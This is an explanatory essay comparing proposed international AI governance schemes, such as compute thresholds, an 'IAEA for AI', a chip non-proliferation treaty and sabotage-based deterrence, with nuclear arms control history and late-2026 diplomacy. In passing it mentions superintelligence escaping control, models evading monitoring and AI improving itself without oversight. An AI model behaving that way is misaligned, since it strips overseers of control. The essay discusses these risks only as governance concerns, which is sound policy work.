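Baker and Daley disagree mainly about what new technology will reveal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, research helps if it makes cheating easier to detect without exposing much else. A chip that reveals only an agreed fact, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, would do this. Software that searches months of power and network data for patterns could also expose more secrets, so it might help less or even do harm. Baker's optimism is therefore more convincing for narrow hardware checks, which aren't ready, than for the broad monitoring available now.

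Daley's cycle of suspicion is an untested prediction, since no AI inspection treaty exists. National intelligence agencies will use better software with or without a treaty, so a treaty would add risk only through the records it provides. Daley proposes to reduce that risk by separating proof of compliance from other information and letting the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. It is still unknown whether this would work against a determined government.

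Both favour starting technical work before a treaty is close, as happened with nuclear testing. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. AI experts would need to work much faster, because the technology would keep changing while they learned to monitor it.

### Why a compute threshold ages

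A duty to declare large training runs needs a definition of "large". The usual measure is the number of calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is easier to check than a model's abilities, and a threshold based on it can apply before training starts, when there is no model to test.

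The same amount of computation produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Suppose a given ability takes one-third as much computation to train each year as it did the year before. A model that at first needed exactly the threshold amount would need one-ninth of it two years later. Developers could then train a model with the ability that worried regulators without having to declare it. The 90% level for weapon-grade uranium doesn't become outdated in this way, because better centrifuges make enrichment cheaper but don't change how enriched uranium must be for a weapon.

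Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in two years, and a threshold that at first covered only a few leading models would soon cover many ordinary ones. Two rivals that want warning of each other's most advanced projects would therefore have to raise the threshold. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would instead have to lower it and inspect more harmless work.

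A threshold on training computation also misses improvements made afterwards. Some models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, with no new training run to declare. Daley therefore regards training computation as a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

An agreement would need a quick way to change its threshold. Baker found that IAEA reforms that needed only a majority vote came years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify. Two rivals can't settle a dispute by majority vote, so either could block a new threshold that would cover its own next project. They could agree in advance on a formula for updating the threshold, but they would have to agree on how to measure progress in training methods.

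## Which nuclear institutions have been proposed as models for AI?

Researchers have proposed AI versions of most of the main nuclear institutions, including an inspection agency, a treaty against the spread of weapons and a balance of mutual threats. No government has adopted one. The talks and pledges of late 2026 were looser than these proposals, and most relied on countries or companies to keep their word.

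### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

For the review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that paired artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA". Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations, but left out those that discussed the comparison without looking closely at a nuclear case. That rule favoured authors who already thought the comparison worthwhile, so the review's finding that it is useful isn't surprising.

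The studies cover four questions: how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years, how rival states can avoid a dangerous race, what international bodies and agreements AI needs, and how a country should regulate AI safety at home. The work on domestic safety is fairly optimistic, probably because a government can copy the nuclear power industry's accident reporting and liability rules without waiting for a rival to agree.

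Hatz mainly finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the two differ. Nuclear strategists developed precise ideas about deterrence and stability that researchers can adapt. Nuclear failures also serve as warnings. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even a very secret AI project. Its developers would then have little time for safety research at the end, so they shouldn't leave it until then. And because statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up the bomb, equally ambitious ideas for AI are easier to raise today.

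None of this gives governments a design to copy, and most studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress that the IAEA model would fit AI poorly. Still, several researchers have described in some detail what an AI version of a nuclear institution would look like.

### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

The boldest nuclear plan would have put the dangerous parts of the industry under a single international owner. In early 1946 a committee led by two Americans, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, asked a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer how to control atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the experts thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations body that would own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel it supplied.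 The body would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, turned this into a tougher American proposal. He presented it to the UN on 14 June 1946, telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Every country would give up making bombs and receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

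The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its uranium and other resources, while the United States could keep making bombs and would hand them over only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue.

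Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the opposite. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it. The UN commission that had debated the plan closed in 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

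Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them where to attack Soviet plants. Coe and Vaynman later modelled this trade-off between openness and security.

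Even so, the Baruch Plan went much further than anyone would have expected before Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can win serious support for radical ideas, but the support may be shallow. Baruch himself wanted an agreement only if the United States made no substantial compromise. Scientists had real influence, but they spent much of their energy on a separate fight over who would run atomic energy in the United States. The American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos (LANL) credits the plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards.

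The plan's clearest warning for AI is about fairness. A RAND study led by Benjamin Boudreaux, included in Hatz's review, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rivals are likely to see an AI plan the same way if it locks in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws the more general lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity.

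*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem of fairness by having the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither would have to accept the other's lead. But each would have to share its best methods with the country it most wants to keep them from, and the rest of the world would still be excluded.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a less ambitious project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. This would be easier to agree on, but it would start without China, which would then have the same reason to object that the Soviet Union had.

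Ownership is another obstacle. In the 1940s states controlled and funded nuclear technology, so the American government could offer to hand its plants over to an international body. Today companies develop most advanced AI, so a government would have to buy their laboratories, seize them or persuade their shareholders before it could make a similar offer.

### An "IAEA for AI"

An agency that inspects AI developers without owning them would require less of governments. Röhrlich notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in US Senate testimony in May 2023. The Pope and the UN secretary-general backed similar ideas that year. Critics pointed out that few supporters had explained what such an agency would do, and Belfield set out to explain it.

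Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help members benefit from AI, much as the IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear technology. Members would have to regulate their own leading developers and eventually let inspectors into their largest data centres. In return they would get help with skills and computing power, and some assurance that other members were also meeting the standards. Belfield would like all the main AI powers to join, but the agency would more likely consist of American allies because of rivalry with China, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of spying.

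The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes would first test new models and compare their results, and regular summits would turn the best methods into common standards. Staff would then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and later monitor large training runs remotely, with inspections as the last stage.

An obvious objection to the IAEA as a model is that it can report a violation but can't stop it. Belfield replies that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful. That claim was easier to defend in 2024, before inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Belfield's more convincing answer is to deny advanced chips to countries that break the rules, so that the agency's findings have consequences.

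Such an agency might also arrive too late. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and the IAEA's standard agreement for full inspections followed only in the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that building an AI agency could take decades but argues that the early stages would be useful on their own. For instance, companies would rather face one set of tests than a dozen. This is a good reason to begin with standards, but doing so offers little protection against a danger that appears in the next few years.

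Critics also say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but don't agree on the danger from AI. Röhrlich thinks this history is too simple, because several people who shaped the early nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. Belfield expects government tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. They could show, for example, whether a model helps criminals break into computers. But two governments can agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about who should have it, especially if their armed forces want to use it.

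Private ownership is a smaller problem for an inspection agency than for an international owner. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that bodies like the UN are often poorly suited to working directly with companies, and often strongly opposed to it. The nuclear system partly solves this problem because governments join the IAEA and then require companies such as Urenco to admit its inspectors. Governments could do the same for AI, and Belfield estimates that they would need to regulate only five to ten very large companies. That number would grow if training became cheaper, and Belfield admits that the scheme would then be much less attractive.

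### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield would back the agency with a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found to be following its rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection a condition of selling nuclear equipment. A country that joined would accept oversight of its largest training runs in exchange for access to the chips.

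The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start the treaty by themselves, because their companies dominate the supply chain. A register of who owns the chips could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. If any chips went missing, the last recorded owner would be responsible. The treaty would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so it would not affect most of the electronics trade.

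Expulsion could hurt a country more than it does in nuclear trade, because chips soon become outdated, whereas an enrichment plant stays useful to a country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty could also divide the world into countries that make the rules and countries that follow them, as many governments have long complained the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, to resent losing access to chips while they set up the required regulation. On paper, the chip treaty would be fairer than the nuclear one, because its leading members would have to accept inspection themselves, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require of the five recognised nuclear powers. In practice, though, it is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting off the United States for breaking the rules.

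China would have less to gain from joining the treaty than it did when Belfield wrote. Belfield argued that existing export controls shut China out completely, whereas the treaty would at least offer a way back in. Since then, the United States has eased its rules on selling some chips to China, and evidence gathered by Nanos and colleagues suggests that smuggling is larger than Belfield thought. China has little reason to accept inspections if it can get chips without them.

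According to Boudreaux's study, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only after each could destroy the other, when both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else. On this view, a similar AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. Other researchers have suggested an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI if they followed rules on its use and shared the benefits. It would need less intrusive monitoring, but someone would still have to choose the countries.

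### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on what ordinary members would get. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which Eisenhower proposed the IAEA. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and work together to keep non-members from acquiring dangerous systems. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most countries willing to accept the conditions could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies should be allowed to join.

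The benefits could include cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power or cash. O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, wants countries in the Global South to help design the package from the start, because some of them feel the IAEA's assistance has fallen short of its promises. Generous sharing would also answer the complaint that the leaders in AI only want to protect their advantage.

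But a member that received chips or model weights could leave and keep them, as North Korea kept its nuclear know-how when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Providing access to models over the internet would be safer for the supplier, who could cut off a former member. But the recipient would then depend on the supplier's goodwill, and some countries distrust promises of nuclear fuel for the same reason.

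Under O'Keefe's proposal, governments would agree on standards and write them into national law, since he doesn't expect them to let an international body regulate their companies directly. Experts from a central organisation would inspect, members would review each other, and powerful members would use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

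This system works best if private companies build most advanced AI and their governments supervise them honestly. O'Keefe warns that a government may be lenient with a company it sees as a national champion, and may be even less willing to restrict its own military projects. Trump's intervention on behalf of Nvidia's chief executive seems to justify this warning. Peer review could expose such favouritism, though smaller members might hesitate to punish the country that supplies their AI.

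### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose an arrangement that requires no signed agreement. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under their AI version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that seemed about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

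Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals of a country building superintelligence would have two reasons to act. If the country kept control of its superintelligence, it might dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could respond with spying, cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, missiles. Each country would give up the chance of a monopoly and gain some protection against a rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, but they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on warnings, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

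The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a country would strike before its rival had used the technology. The attacks on Iran's enrichment programme are a closer precedent, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention one of them, the Stuxnet computer attack. This precedent is discouraging, because after the later bombing of Iran's plants, inspectors could not account for the country's uranium. Similarly, the owner of an attacked data centre might still have copies of the model elsewhere.

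A country would also have to know when its rival was getting close. In the late 1940s some American generals and writers called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why it never happened, including a public tired of war and the likely Soviet invasion of Western Europe. American officials also knew too little about the Soviet programme to choose targets, and were too confident of their lead to feel much urgency. An intelligence agency watching a rival's AI companies could have the same problems, or could mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

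Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make countries more willing to accept inspections that would prevent such errors. They suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one was following the rules, though they call this speculative. An AI inspector would reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy if both sides trusted it.

A second part of the strategy is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The great powers would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states while continuing to compete with each other. China and the United States could both benefit from that, whereas current American chip controls are aimed at China. Dangerous open-weight models would remain a problem.

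Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter alternative, a worldwide "pause button" that wouldn't depend on trust alone. It would block training runs above a set size, using limits built into chips, a register of chip owners and production quotas. They cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models, but those treaties have no equivalent of a built-in limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues also don't assume that the technology or the political will exists yet.

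### What governments were discussing in late 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but on measures far short of a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

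The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise. The incident channel is more practical because it can help in an emergency even if the two sides agree on nothing else.

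On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would have a wider reach than an agency of American allies. But the group works by consensus, so the compact may end up as a statement of principles.

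### Limits proposed by AI companies

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI laboratories would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. Each company would give up the freedom to race ahead and gain some assurance that its competitors would wait too.

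Such limits need a common measure. Earlier in November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how many mistakes the model still makes, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though this let competitors see how far the company had got. It also quotes an employee of the independent evaluator METR, who considers the loss a better guide than the amount of computing power used because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute.

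Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three weaknesses in using the loss as a limit. One is that the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when developers reward the model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on ability, so a limit based on the loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

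Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker. And if a limit applied only to the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Similarly, after the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, both fitted more warheads to each missile.

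Kaplan would therefore track the finished model's overall ability, its skill at avoiding monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside the loss. This would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on, because companies would have to combine several uncertain tests into one decision.

Pachocki's plan relies on each laboratory to adopt the limits and keep to them, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his proposed principles include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control. A law could bind companies that refused to adopt limits voluntarily, but an American law alone would not bind their Chinese competitors.

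These plans borrow from nuclear practice to different degrees.

| Plan | Closest nuclear practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow | Many AI incidents would start in private companies |
| Manchester Compact | The IAEA's combination of outside checks and peaceful uses | No treaty or inspection agency yet |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Agreed limits on missiles and warheads | Companies would set the limits, and no inspectors would check them |
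| Amodei's principles for legislation | National regulation of nuclear power stations | Regulators would have to judge abilities that are still hard to measure |

Of the four, only the Manchester Compact resembles the international controls on enrichment, and only loosely. None makes access to chips a reward for accepting inspections, the central idea Belfield and O'Keefe took from the nuclear system. The United States already restricts the chips, but it hasn't offered China access in exchange for opening Chinese data centres to inspection.
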